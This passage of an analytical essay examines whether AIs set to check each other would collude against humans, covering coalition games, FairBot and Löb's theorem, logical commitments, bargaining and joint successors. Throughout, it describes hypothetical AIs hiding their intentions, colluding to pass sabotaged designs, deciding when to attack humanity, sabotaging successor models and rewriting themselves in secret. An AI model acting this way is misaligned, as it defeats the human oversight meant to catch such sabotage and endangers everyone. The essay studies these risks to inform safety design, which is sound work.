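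An unstable pact between AIs also doesn't guarantee human safety. In the case where any two players can win, if all three pairs are equally likely to form, the two AIs ally against humans one time in three. Peoples who had to choose sides between colonial powers faced a similar gamble, with very mixed results, and humans couldn't try again after a takeover.

How much a coalition of AIs needs humans depends on which skills the AIs lack. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk on cooperation and collective agency, describes coalition games in which each player has certain skills and a group can perform a task only if its members together have all the skills the task requires. Suppose a takeover requires planning, breaking into computers, and a workforce to keep power stations and chip factories running. As long as only humans can supply that workforce, the two AIs cannot win without them,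 but they can once robots can do the work. Humans therefore have a reason to be careful about which technology they request, because a design for a cheap general-purpose robot could make them dispensable, while a better desalination plant would not.

These calculations assume that all three players can negotiate and will keep their agreements. Yudkowsky also argued that AIs can predict each other's reasoning well enough to rely on a deal, whereas humans cannot predict the AIs' reasoning. The commenter answered that if the gap in ability is that wide, humans probably have too little power to be worth recruiting. The two therefore agree more than they seem to about superintelligences, and the commenter's symmetry between humans and AIs applies only while humans still have something substantial to offer.

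### AIs that partly share human goals

More hopefully, it also seemed unrealistic to the commenter that none of twenty powerful AIs would share human goals even in part. Suppose one wants to preserve humans but abolish their pleasure, and another wants to preserve them and increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave their pleasure alone. If the AIs' mistakes differ, the mistakes partly cancel, so a coalition of partly aligned AIs can be better for humans than any of its members alone.

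On this account, such AIs would form a coalition around humanity because human goals are the closest thing they have to shared goals. They might find each other using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. AIs with no concern for humans could form only a coalition of convenience, which would split into warring factions if it won.

The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in World War II, arguing that the democracies were closer to their own citizens, and hence to each other, while Germany and Japan had little in common and would eventually have fought each other had they won. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did the most to win the war in Europe, and that democracies readily cooperate with autocracies when they benefit from it. The commenter conceded that the Soviet Union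 had first sided with the Axis and that the coalitions were not pure. The example seems to fit the three-player game better than a theory of shared values, because the Soviet Union was a valuable ally for what its army could do.

The argument also depends on the AIs' mistakes being largely independent. Some people who study how training goes wrong expect it to produce similar simplified substitutes for the intended goal each time, because the training method favors them. The resulting goals might look random to humans but differ little between training runs. In that case, the mistakes would not cancel out, and AIs at odds with humans would have less reason to be at odds with each other.

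One participant asked what success would look like and could still imagine only twenty AIs killing humanity and dividing up the universe, with a small part of it now closer to what humans would want. The commenter thought that an AI designed to increase people's power to act would have no reason to kill them, but gave little weight to Drexler's proposal that humans stay in charge and use the AIs as services. Even on the hopeful view, partly aligned AIs would do more to improve humanity's chance of survival than to keep humans in control.

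The chance that at least one of the AIs cares about human survival deserves some weight. Even one such AI might get the others to agree to spare the Earth, since they would be giving up only a tiny part of the universe. But anyone who counts on this is no longer claiming that the plan works when none of the AIs shares human goals.

### Rivals that attack early

The blogger titotal, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that rival AIs could gain by waiting together but argues that they wouldn't manage it. The post disputes the scenario in which an AI hides its intentions for years while it gathers strength. If developers keep releasing AIs with different goals, each new one threatens the AI that is waiting, and the result is a battle royale.

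In titotal's model, an AI has to beat humanity and then beat the other AIs. If the AIs are equally strong, its overall chance of success is its chance of beating humanity divided by the number of AIs. Suppose there is one AI today, with a 1% chance of beating humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, the AI should wait. Between six and seven years from now, it will be certain to beat humanity but will have about fourteen rivals, so its overall chance will be about 7%. It attacks then, because waiting longer would only add rivals.

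If the two growth rates are swapped, the AI's overall chance of success is never better than the 1% it has today, so it should attack at once. The same would be true if it started at 0.01%. The weaker an AI's prospects of improving, the sooner it has to attack, so titotal expects slow improvement to produce a series of doomed attacks.

Software updates give an AI less time to act. If version one wants red paperclips and version two wants blue ones, version one gains nothing from version two's success. To get red paperclips, it has to escape, sabotage version two or attack before engineers switch it off.

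Competition between AIs with different goals would sometimes help humans, because some AIs would inform on a rival without being offered a reward. An AI whose plan depends on seeming friendly has a strong reason to expose a rival, since doing so wins human trust and removes a competitor. An AI that needs living humans for its own purposes, however unpleasant, must also stop any rival whose plan would kill them all.

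To show why alliances would break down, titotal gives payoffs for two AIs. If both wait and build up their strength, each gets 50. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only because attacking first pays one point more than when both wait. If attacking first were worth 49 instead, this would be an assurance game, and two AIs that trusted each other could wait together until they were ready to defeat humanity.

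titotal considers that possibility as well. A coalition could share knowledge and destroy any AI that refused to join, which might be the worst outcome of all for humans. titotal doubts that it would last among AIs that all plan to kill each other. Some readers answered that an AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue could agree on a universe of 70% red and 30% blue, which would suit both better than a war. Others doubted that either would keep to such a bargain.

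If no such bargain holds, an AI that came close to winning would face every other AI at once. titotal expects the rest to side with humans against it, then against the next leader, and so on. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, AI researcher Beren Millidge describes a similar pattern in evolution. When one species spreads, others gain by specializing against it, and it loses its advantage. Millidge likens this to coalition politics, in which everyone bands together against whoever is taking over. Such a balance tends to preserve variety, but it does not protect any particular species, so humans would still need to be useful to the coalition.

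The other AIs also have to notice the leader in time to stop it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that in a world where many people own powerful AIs that follow orders, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding while they improve their AI's intelligence and weapons. An unaligned AI could use the same tactic. If it worked, its rivals would have had no chance to stop it, even though they all had good reason to.

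## How AIs could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code

AIs that would all gain from colluding still need a reason to trust each other. People rely on contracts, courts and reputations for this, but AIs plotting under human supervision could hardly use any of them. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently capable AIs would not need them, because each could work out what the others will do by reasoning about their code. The idea draws on a branch of game theory in which the players are computer programs and the central results are mathematically proven.

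### Programs that recognize their own code

In the desalination example, B and C cooperate with each other by staying silent about A's sabotage, and either one betrays the other by informing. Each gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both inform, while an AI that informs alone gets 5.

Suppose B and C are copies of one program and receive identical inputs. They must make the same choice, so each gets either 3 or 1, and a program that takes this into account stays silent. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that any two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning "superrationality" and thought the players needed only to know that they had similar abilities. That claim is controversial, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) started from a stronger assumption,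 that each player can to some extent predict what the other will do. Christiano and Yudkowsky, two of the paper's six authors, later disagreed about collusion.

Programs can predict each other if they can read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before acting. He defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

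The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program betrays, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither has a reason to switch, even though they play only once and nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards.

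Cooperation that depends on having identical code breaks very easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two programs defect against each other. Two versions in different programming languages would also defect. If AIs had no better method, their developers could prevent collusion by training each one separately, since no two would then have the same code.

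### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and betrays if it doesn't. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, because FairBot will then never find a proof that a betraying opponent will cooperate.

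Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is less obvious, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both searches for a proof must fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, every one of them either predicted betrayal or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

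Write □P for the statement that P has a proof. The theorem applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove that □P implies P, then it can also prove P:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

(The symbol ⊢ means that the system can prove what follows it.) By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. This is surprising, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove this for every P. Critch illustrates the result with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If the system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis itself, which is false, so the system would not be sound.

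In the case of two FairBots, the implication follows from how they are written, because finding a proof is what makes them cooperate. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and Q be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The proof has five steps:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first will, so □P → Q. For the same reason, □Q → P. Anyone can prove both by reading the code.
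2. It follows that if P and Q both have proofs, both are true: (□P ∧ □Q) → (P ∧ Q).
3. A proof of "P and Q" gives a proof of each: □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q).
5. Step 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the system can prove P ∧ Q.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses it to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

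The steps do not require the two programs to be identical. The programs can be written in different languages, and they can even use different proof systems if those systems have enough in common. Training the AIs separately would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of cooperation.

The outcome depends heavily on the exact wording of the rule. Suppose a program betrays only if it can prove that its opponent will betray it, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs betray each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof follows the same five steps, with "betrays" in place of "cooperates".

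FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 5 by betraying it. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but betrays programs that always cooperate.

They defend this with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate to make its host sicker but doesn't, so it is "cooperating" in a sort of prisoner's dilemma. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. They add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behavior and mutate accordingly. Critics of the proposal expect humans to be in the virus's position, since superintelligences would have little reason to reward people whose choices cannot depend on what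 the AIs will actually do.

### Limited computing time

FairBot as described can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch, who was then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop searching after proofs of k characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a program with limit k, such as "two FairBots with this limit cooperate". Suppose a proof system can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For proof systems designed to make proofs easy to check, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

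He then extended the result from FairBot to any program that follows a principle of fairness, which is to cooperate if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The proof must fit within a length limit that rises with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough. This is the most worrying of the theorems for the proposal, because it applies even to AIs that have nothing else in common.

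The theorem does not give a practical value for the threshold. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so no program could try them all, even though a proof of that length would be very short. A capable AI would search more cleverly, and the five steps above fit on half a page. But they are short because FairBot's code is short, and a proof about an AI with many thousands of times as much code might be far longer.

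Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium", which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites, describes a program that can cooperate without using proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 1%, each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the top, so two of these programs always cooperate with each other.

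The method carries a small risk of exploitation. An opponent that always betrays gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, or 1.04 on average. It would have got 3 by cooperating, so the risk gives it no reason to betray. The method also requires each AI to run the other about a hundred levels deep, which would take a lot of computation if the AIs were large and would be impossible if neither had a copy of the other.

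### The staples maximizer and the paperclip maximizer

In the "AGI Ruin" list, which MIRI also published, Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to the proposal. In his example, humans ask an AI that secretly wants to maximize staples to design nanosystems, machines built from molecule-sized parts. A second AI, which secretly wants to maximize paperclips, checks the designs for sabotage. The designer makes a logical commitment to share half the universe with any agent that checks its designs and lets them through. A logical commitment is a promise that is credible because the other party can verify from how the promiser reasons that it will be kept.

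The checker has to act first, by approving the design. Once the takeover has succeeded, the designer could keep everything, so the checker couldn't rely on an ordinary promise to share. It must understand the designer's reasoning well enough to see that the designer will still share after the takeover. It must also recognize that the design contains something capable of a takeover, since otherwise there would be nothing to share.

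The designer can offer the checker half the universe without knowing that the checker wants paperclips, because that share would be useful for almost any goal. But it is a lot to give away, so the designer should make the offer only if it expects to face a checker that can verify the commitment and would otherwise report the design.

How sure the checker must be that the designer will share depends on the payoffs. In the earlier model, the universe was worth 1,000,000, a takeover had an even chance of success, and informing was worth 90. If the checker assigns probability c to the designer sharing, staying silent is worth 250,000 × c. That is more than 90 whenever c is above about one in 2,800, so a checker with these payoffs would hardly need a proof. If the checker would lose 10,000 from a failed plot, c would have to be above 2%. Without that loss, an AI with a use for only 1,000 units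 would have to be at least 18% sure. Promises between AIs therefore need much less backing when the AIs are ambitious and have little to fear, and humans can raise the level of trust required by changing the payoffs.

Yudkowsky writes that human-level intelligences cannot cooperate with a superintelligence this way because they cannot verify its commitment. People can only judge whether its promise looks sincere. A superintelligence that understands this has no reason to keep the promise, because a false one could have looked the same and led people to the same decision. Yudkowsky adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify its promises would not need to set several AIs against each other, since they could deal with one directly or, better still, build one they knew would cooperate.

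Two AIs at a human level of reasoning could not verify such commitments either, so Yudkowsky's point applies only to AIs above a threshold. He also describes a version of the example in which the designer hides a new superintelligence in the design. The checker then needs to understand only the design, not the designer.

### Partners whose code an AI cannot read

AIs under human supervision might not have access to each other's code, but Yudkowsky does not think this would protect people. His list refers to AIs reasoning about "probability distributions over" each other's code. In the discussion of Drexler's post, he suggested that an AI could imagine a range of minds its partners might have, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is above some threshold. He acknowledged that a practical rule would be more complicated.

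The break-even chance of informing in the model of twenty AIs was about 26%, so the threshold here would be about 74%. Suppose an AI thinks that 60% of possible minds would always stay silent, 10% would always inform, and 30% follow the same rule as itself. If it expects the rule-followers to stay silent, it estimates that 90% of minds would stay silent, so it does too. If it expects them to inform, its estimate falls to 60%, so it informs. Either expectation is correct if all the rule-followers share it, so an AI can't work out from the rule alone which to adopt.

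Humans could also affect the estimate. If the AI believed that 30% of possible minds always inform and only 10% follow the rule, even its more optimistic estimate would be 70%, and it would inform.

Thane Ruthenis, a critic of the proposal, gives a reason to expect the AIs to agree anyway. He argues that in a given situation and with given goals, some action is most likely to succeed, and that getting better at making decisions means getting better at predicting which one. Since there is only one reality to predict, AIs that improve their reasoning will end up reasoning in similar ways, wherever they started. Each can then predict the others by examining its own thinking. If it concludes that it should join the plot, it can infer that the others have concluded the same, so the AIs can conspire without sending each other messages.

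Ruthenis compares this to two criminals who have agreed to say they were in a café. If they know each other well, they can give matching answers about what they ate without having discussed it. A third suspect who doesn't know them will give a different answer and look like a liar, even if the other two bear him no ill will. Humans might be shut out of an agreement between AIs in the same way.

An AI could still pretend to cooperate while planning to betray the others. Ruthenis replies that good reasoners would reject this policy, because if it were better, all the AIs would adopt it, none could trust the others, and all would be worse off. This is the superrational argument again, and it assumes that each AI reasons as if it were choosing for all of them. An AI that took the others' choices as fixed could agree with them about every fact and still betray them.

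There is also no single best action in an assurance game, where two answers are correct even with perfect knowledge of everything else.

Drexler raises another difficulty in his 2022 restatement. An AI clever enough to infer that others exist should also infer that their knowledge and roles differ from its own, and that some of them are judges and competitors, so it would recognize that colluding with them was risky or infeasible. Ruthenis's argument partly allows for this, because the best action depends on an AI's goals and situation. Two AIs that reason in exactly the same way can still reach different decisions if one is designing a machine and the other is rewarded for finding faults in it. Ruthenis's argument is strongest for copies of one model in similar roles, such as the thousand or so OpenAI agents that unanimously decided against informing a human. Copies would think alike even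 if superintelligences never converged.

### Networks nobody can read

The proofs about FairBot assume that each program can read the other's code and that this is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of code notably artificial, and say the computations might be intractably long even for versions with limited searches. They claim to have shown only that a more advanced decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

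Today's AI systems fit these assumptions less well than ordinary software does. A trained network has no line of code like FairBot's explicit instruction to cooperate if it finds a proof. To prove that the network is fair, someone would have to show how its enormous array of numbers makes it behave in every relevant situation.

Yudkowsky can consistently hold that neural networks are opaque to people but readable by superintelligences, since a much better mind might understand what people cannot. But the theorems do not establish that superintelligences could read them, so this is an additional premise. The AIs might also have to rely on probabilities instead of proofs. Barasz and colleagues list probabilistic reasoning among their open problems and expect it to bring in all the complications of bargaining.

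Opacity doesn't stop copies of a single network from using the oldest and crudest method, because an AI can compare two files without understanding either. This gives the proposal's supporters a reason to avoid setting copies against each other. But the comparison guarantees less than it does for Tennenholtz's programs, since copies with different instructions or information may act differently.

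Better tools for reading neural networks could help humans find out what an AI is planning. But if the AIs could use the same tools on each other, they would also have a better basis for logical commitments.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

Even AIs that could read each other perfectly would face a choice among many program equilibria. Two programs that always betray are in equilibrium, because neither player gains by replacing its program alone. The two FairBots are also in equilibrium. Game theorists have proved "folk theorems" showing that, roughly, programs in such games can sustain any outcome in which every player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

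That leaves many ways of dividing a universe. The staples maximizer could offer the checker half, or 40%, or 10%, and refuse any other terms. Each division is stable if both AIs have settled on it, since even 10% is better than nothing. But if each insists on 60%, they have no deal, and reading each other's code doesn't help them reach one. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural counterparts of FairBot in other games have the same weakness. They turn the original game into one of coordination or bargaining without showing how to resolve it.

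Agreement gets harder with more players. Barasz and colleagues find it easier to imagine two programs cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma than three agreeing how to divide a prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts the split. A plot by twenty AIs that one informer can stop would be even harder to agree on, because all twenty must accept. Theorists have found ways to secure cooperation among many players, even when some could join together to betray the rest, so the AIs might still manage it. But these results assume that the game and its payoffs are already specified.

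There is also no best program for all the AIs to adopt, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that betrays it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues describe a program they call TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always betrays. They do not expect such programs to arise naturally.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies the choice among equilibria directly. It lists the equilibria for a fixed library of programs and examines which ones a population reaches as higher-scoring programs become more common. It then varies how much the programs can see of each other, which is close to what supporters of the proposal would like to control.

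These difficulties may slow capable AIs down rather than stop them. An equal split is an obvious place to start, and AIs that can negotiate can try to work out the rest. But they must all settle on the same agreement before one of them stops waiting and informs on the others.

### AIs that consider only causes

The way an AI makes decisions could also prevent cooperation. Under causal decision theory, one of the main theories of rational choice, an agent judges an act only by the effects it causes. Critch describes two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms, each about to print its answer. Neither answer can affect the other, so by this standard betrayal is better for each FairBot, because it raises its payoff from 3 to 5.

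He considers this reasoning misplaced. The other FairBot cooperates only because it has proved that this one will, so no program can betray a FairBot that cooperates. Not all theorists accept that this makes cooperation rational. The economist Ken Binmore, who studied games between programs in the 1980s, rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

For the humans in the proposal, which decision theory the AIs follow matters more than which is correct. After a successful takeover, a designer that considers only the effects of its acts would keep the whole universe, because it would gain nothing by sharing. A checker that could read the designer's reasoning would foresee this and report it to the humans. So people would have some protection if they could build AIs that consider only the effects of their acts.

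A causal reasoner might avoid the problem by planning ahead. If it knows that a checker will read its code, then changing that code to make itself keep promises has an ordinary causal effect on what the checker does. Submitting FairBot in Tennenholtz's game is a choice of this kind, and a causal reasoner would make it. This only works if the AI can change itself before the checker reads its code, and if the checker knows that the AI won't change back.

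One commenter on Drexler's post wanted AIs that treat even their own copies as separate agents, but did not know how to engineer them. Drexler replied that only some sets of copies would collude, and that people could limit what copies communicate or use systems that are not copies. Training might produce causal reasoners anyway, but their developers would need evidence that it had, and that the AIs would keep reasoning this way as they became more capable.

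### Drexler's demand for a theorem

Drexler objected that critics had dismissed promising approaches without an adequate argument. Dismissing them, he wrote, requires "something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". Yudkowsky answered that nobody should expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would betray the others, although getting this to help humanity would raise separate problems. But he added that some possible superintelligences also share human values, and that a superintelligence could even firmly believe that 222 + 222 = 555. He thought the relevant question was which minds people can actually produce by training networks before it is too late.

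The theorems about FairBot do not meet Drexler's demand because they show only that certain programs cooperate under certain conditions. To rule out his approach, a theorem would also have to cover AIs that cannot read each other's code or are not fair in Critch's sense. Such a theorem is unlikely, since it is easy to write a program that always informs on other AIs.

Builders would still have to find an arrangement that works. Yudkowsky accepted that people could probably train relatively weak AIs that would fail to cooperate, so the two sides disagree most about stronger systems, which nobody has yet been able to study.

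### Language models that read each other's programs

People have found it hard to write programs that make good use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that code analysis proved so fragile in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organizers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

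Language models can now do some of this reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave them 239 human-written programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with random text. So the models were mostly following the programs' logic, not just recognizing famous strategies. They did worse on programs that make random choices.

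The checker in the earlier calculation needed only a 1 in 2,800 chance that the designer would share. An AI with similar payoffs wouldn't need proof, and could act on readings much less reliable than these, which had an error rate of 12 to 16%. The greater difficulty is that the models read short programs written by people, not each other's networks. Predicting what a network will do after a takeover is far harder.

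In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other, then revise them over ten rounds. Before each revision, a copy could study its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies only to maximize their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried the most tricks but did not score substantially better than their opponents.

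In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models soon switched from programs that analyze the opponent's code to simple ones that respond to the opponent's past moves. These were mostly variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperation therefore came to depend largely on repeated play, which would be of little use for a takeover that can happen only once. However, the models still read each other's code between rounds, and more than 90% of the later programs showed some sign of responding to the opponent's previous program.

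The researchers then calculated which types would spread if higher-scoring ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could become established. In the Coin Game, where two players collect colored coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, the simple score-maximizers displaced all the other types. Transparency also failed to produce cooperation in an earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, in which AIs learned by trial and error while able to see each other's strategies.

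The models may have learned about tit-for-tat from their training data, and models have improved since 2025. All of these games also had two players and perfect transparency. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave larger groups, where some players might collude against others, to future work. They hope that readable programs will help AIs cooperate safely and let people inspect what the AIs are doing, but in the proposal, cooperation between the AIs is the danger.

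*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners betrayed each other more readily in games played only once. The paper argues that the same reasoning leads to conditional cooperation once an AI can read its opponent's policy, so the betrayals may have resulted as much from the AIs' inability to read each other's policies as from their dispositions. If so, people who test AIs only against opponents they cannot read will often see them inform on each other, as the proposal requires, and may wrongly expect this to continue among AIs that have learned to read each other.

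## How AIs could strike a bargain, and whether humans could join it

AIs could collude without reading each other's code. Governments that distrust each other sign treaties, and rival firms settle lawsuits, because a fight would leave both sides worse off than a compromise. Rival AIs could compromise for the same reason, and so could humans and AIs. Some people hope that humans can prevent collusion by offering the AIs a better deal than they would get from colluding.

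### Why rivals settle

Suppose two AIs could go to war over a prize worth 1. Each would have an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each AI, while an equal split is worth 0.5. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, uses the same numbers for a war between humans and AIs, so the argument for splitting the prize could help humans as well as AIs.

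If one side is stronger, the terms change, but both sides still have a reason to settle. If A had a three-quarters chance of winning, fighting would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both would prefer any division that gave A between 0.6 and 0.8. As long as they agree on the odds, they can share the fifth that war would destroy.

The AIs may disagree about the odds of winning. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each values fighting at 0.56, and no division can give both of them that much. AIs that could examine each other closely would probably disagree about the odds less often than governments do. Salib gave two more causes of war in his podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. Sometimes the prize can't be divided, as with world domination, which only one country can achieve, and sometimes a leader gains from a war that hurts the country. AIs could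 draw lots for an indivisible prize, provided the loser accepted the result.

That proviso applies to every settlement. If A could win 80% of the time by attacking without warning, doing so would be worth 0.64 to A, more than its half, and B can work this out too. The AIs therefore have a good reason to make an agreement, but they also need a way to enforce it.

### Inspection and redesign

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss several ways AIs could strike a bargain in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. The most direct is for the AIs to inspect each other's minds, so that one could check whether another meant to steal from it.

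To check that B would keep a bargain, A would need B's complete network and the skill to understand it. A would also have to know that this network controls B's actions. B could show A an honest version of itself while keeping a treacherous one on another computer, or it could change its mind after the inspection. A would therefore have to keep monitoring both B's network and its computers. While humans run those computers, A could hardly do this without their noticing.

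If the AIs' minds are too tangled to read, they could redesign themselves to be readable, so that others can see they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this might be a lot of trouble, but think it could be worthwhile because guaranteed trust would make many new deals possible. Each AI would have to rebuild itself without changing what it wants, which is its own version of the alignment problem. It would also need permission to rewrite itself, or a way to do so in secret.

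Going first would be risky, since B could exploit A once A had visibly become incapable of betrayal. A could protect itself by promising to cooperate only with partners that had made the same change. The risk of detection by humans is harder to avoid. If A's mind became simple enough for B to read, humans might be able to read it too, especially with help from an AI that wanted the reward for informing.

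### A joint successor

The AIs could also build a joint successor, a new AI that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, and hand it all their resources. Ruthenis, who argued that good reasoners converge, considers this the obvious way for superintelligences to divide their gains. They would have to trust each other only until the handover, because afterwards none of them would have the power to break the agreement.

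He suggests that the successor should maximize a weighted sum of its builders' goals. With two AIs, that would be

*w* × (A's satisfaction) + (1 − *w*) × (B's satisfaction),

where *w* is the weight they agree to give A. If each AI values a share of the universe at its square root, equal weights give each of them half, and a weight of two-thirds for A gives A four-fifths. The formula works badly for AIs whose satisfaction rises in direct proportion to their share. Any weight above one-half then gives A everything, and with equal weights the successor has no reason to prefer one division to another. Such AIs would have to build the split itself into the successor, or draw lots for the weights. They would also have to agree on a scale, because A could double its influence by reporting its satisfaction in units half the size.

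More fundamentally, each AI must be able to specify its goals precisely enough to put them into another machine. Ruthenis argues that the alignment problem must have a solution, and that superintelligences would find it. That is plausible, but AIs nearer the human level might be no better at alignment than their makers. If they built a more powerful successor, they would risk creating something that shared none of their goals, as humans do now.

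Humans could not take part in such a project on equal terms. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could not design a trustworthy mind themselves, or tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. An AI that had solved alignment could explain the solution, but Ruthenis sees no reason why it would, since every extra party to the deal would reduce its share. People also could not tell whether the explanation was true.

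### Before the successor takes charge

Ruthenis doubts that the AIs could create the successor while humans are in control. They would have to take over first, then build it, and then hand over their resources. Until the handover, each AI would still have its own power and could sabotage the project to favor its own goals, or attack the others.

He points out that humans sometimes coordinate on projects like this, as with international treaties, and thinks superintelligences surely could too. He also suggests that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it has the goals they agreed on. Existing cryptography can show that the program about to run is the one everybody approved. But to show that this program has particular goals, the AIs would first need a precise test for whether a program has those goals.

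The temptation to attack grows with the number of AIs. Suppose again that a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. With two AIs, each expects half the prize from the successor and gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 62.5%. With twenty, each expects a twentieth of the prize and gains by attacking if its chance of defeating all the others is above 6.25%. A pact among twenty AIs would be safe only if none was much stronger than average.

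This danger might not persuade many AIs to inform. In the earlier model, the universe was worth 1,000,000, a takeover had an even chance of success, and informing was worth 90. Suppose every AI expected the pact to collapse into a war that destroyed a fifth of the universe. An AI with a one-in-twenty chance of winning that war would still value silence at 0.5 × 0.05 × 800,000 = 20,000. But an AI with a one-in-10,000 chance would value silence at only 40, so it would do better to inform. Humans looking for an informer should therefore pay particular attention to the weakest AIs, which have the most to fear from the others once humans are gone.

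The AIs might avoid the gap if humans had asked them to design the next generation of AI. They could then build their successor before the takeover, with humans paying for it, and humans might even put the successor in charge.

### Who negotiates with whom

Ruthenis thinks the debate has relied too much on unusual decision theory and code inspection. He believes in both, but argues that a more ordinary mechanism would be enough for AIs to strike a bargain. Powerful parties that hate each other often combine to exploit weaker ones, as oligarchs and rival colonizers have done. He thinks they do so because they can communicate better and more often with each other than with the weak. Each round of talks gives participants another chance to protect their interests, so the eventual agreement favors those who took part in the most rounds.

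He illustrates this with a clever member of a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonize. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. The tribesman offers to help one of them trap the other in exchange for protection. The offer is sensible and he asks for little in return, so the nation considers it. But before its next meeting with him, it meets its rival many times, and in one of those meetings, to win a minor point, it hints that the tribe dislikes the rival. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the tribesman's offer less valuable. Eventually the rival works out the scheme and makes the nation a better offer, on matters the tribesman has never heard of.

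AIs could have a much larger advantage. If they thought a thousand times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of almost three years to negotiate among themselves while a human committee spent a day considering a proposal. They could also offer each other far more than humans could. Ruthenis imagines humans offering an AI two extra paperclips for good work while it discusses with the other AIs how to divide a galaxy.

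Speed matters less if humans announce a fixed reward for informing, as competition authorities do with cartels, instead of negotiating. An AI can then accept at any time without a meeting. The AIs could still make each other better offers, but the human offer would remain open while they negotiated. In Ruthenis's story, the two nations can also meet as often as they like, whereas the AIs' makers would try to control who can talk to whom.

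### Colonial rivals and their local allies

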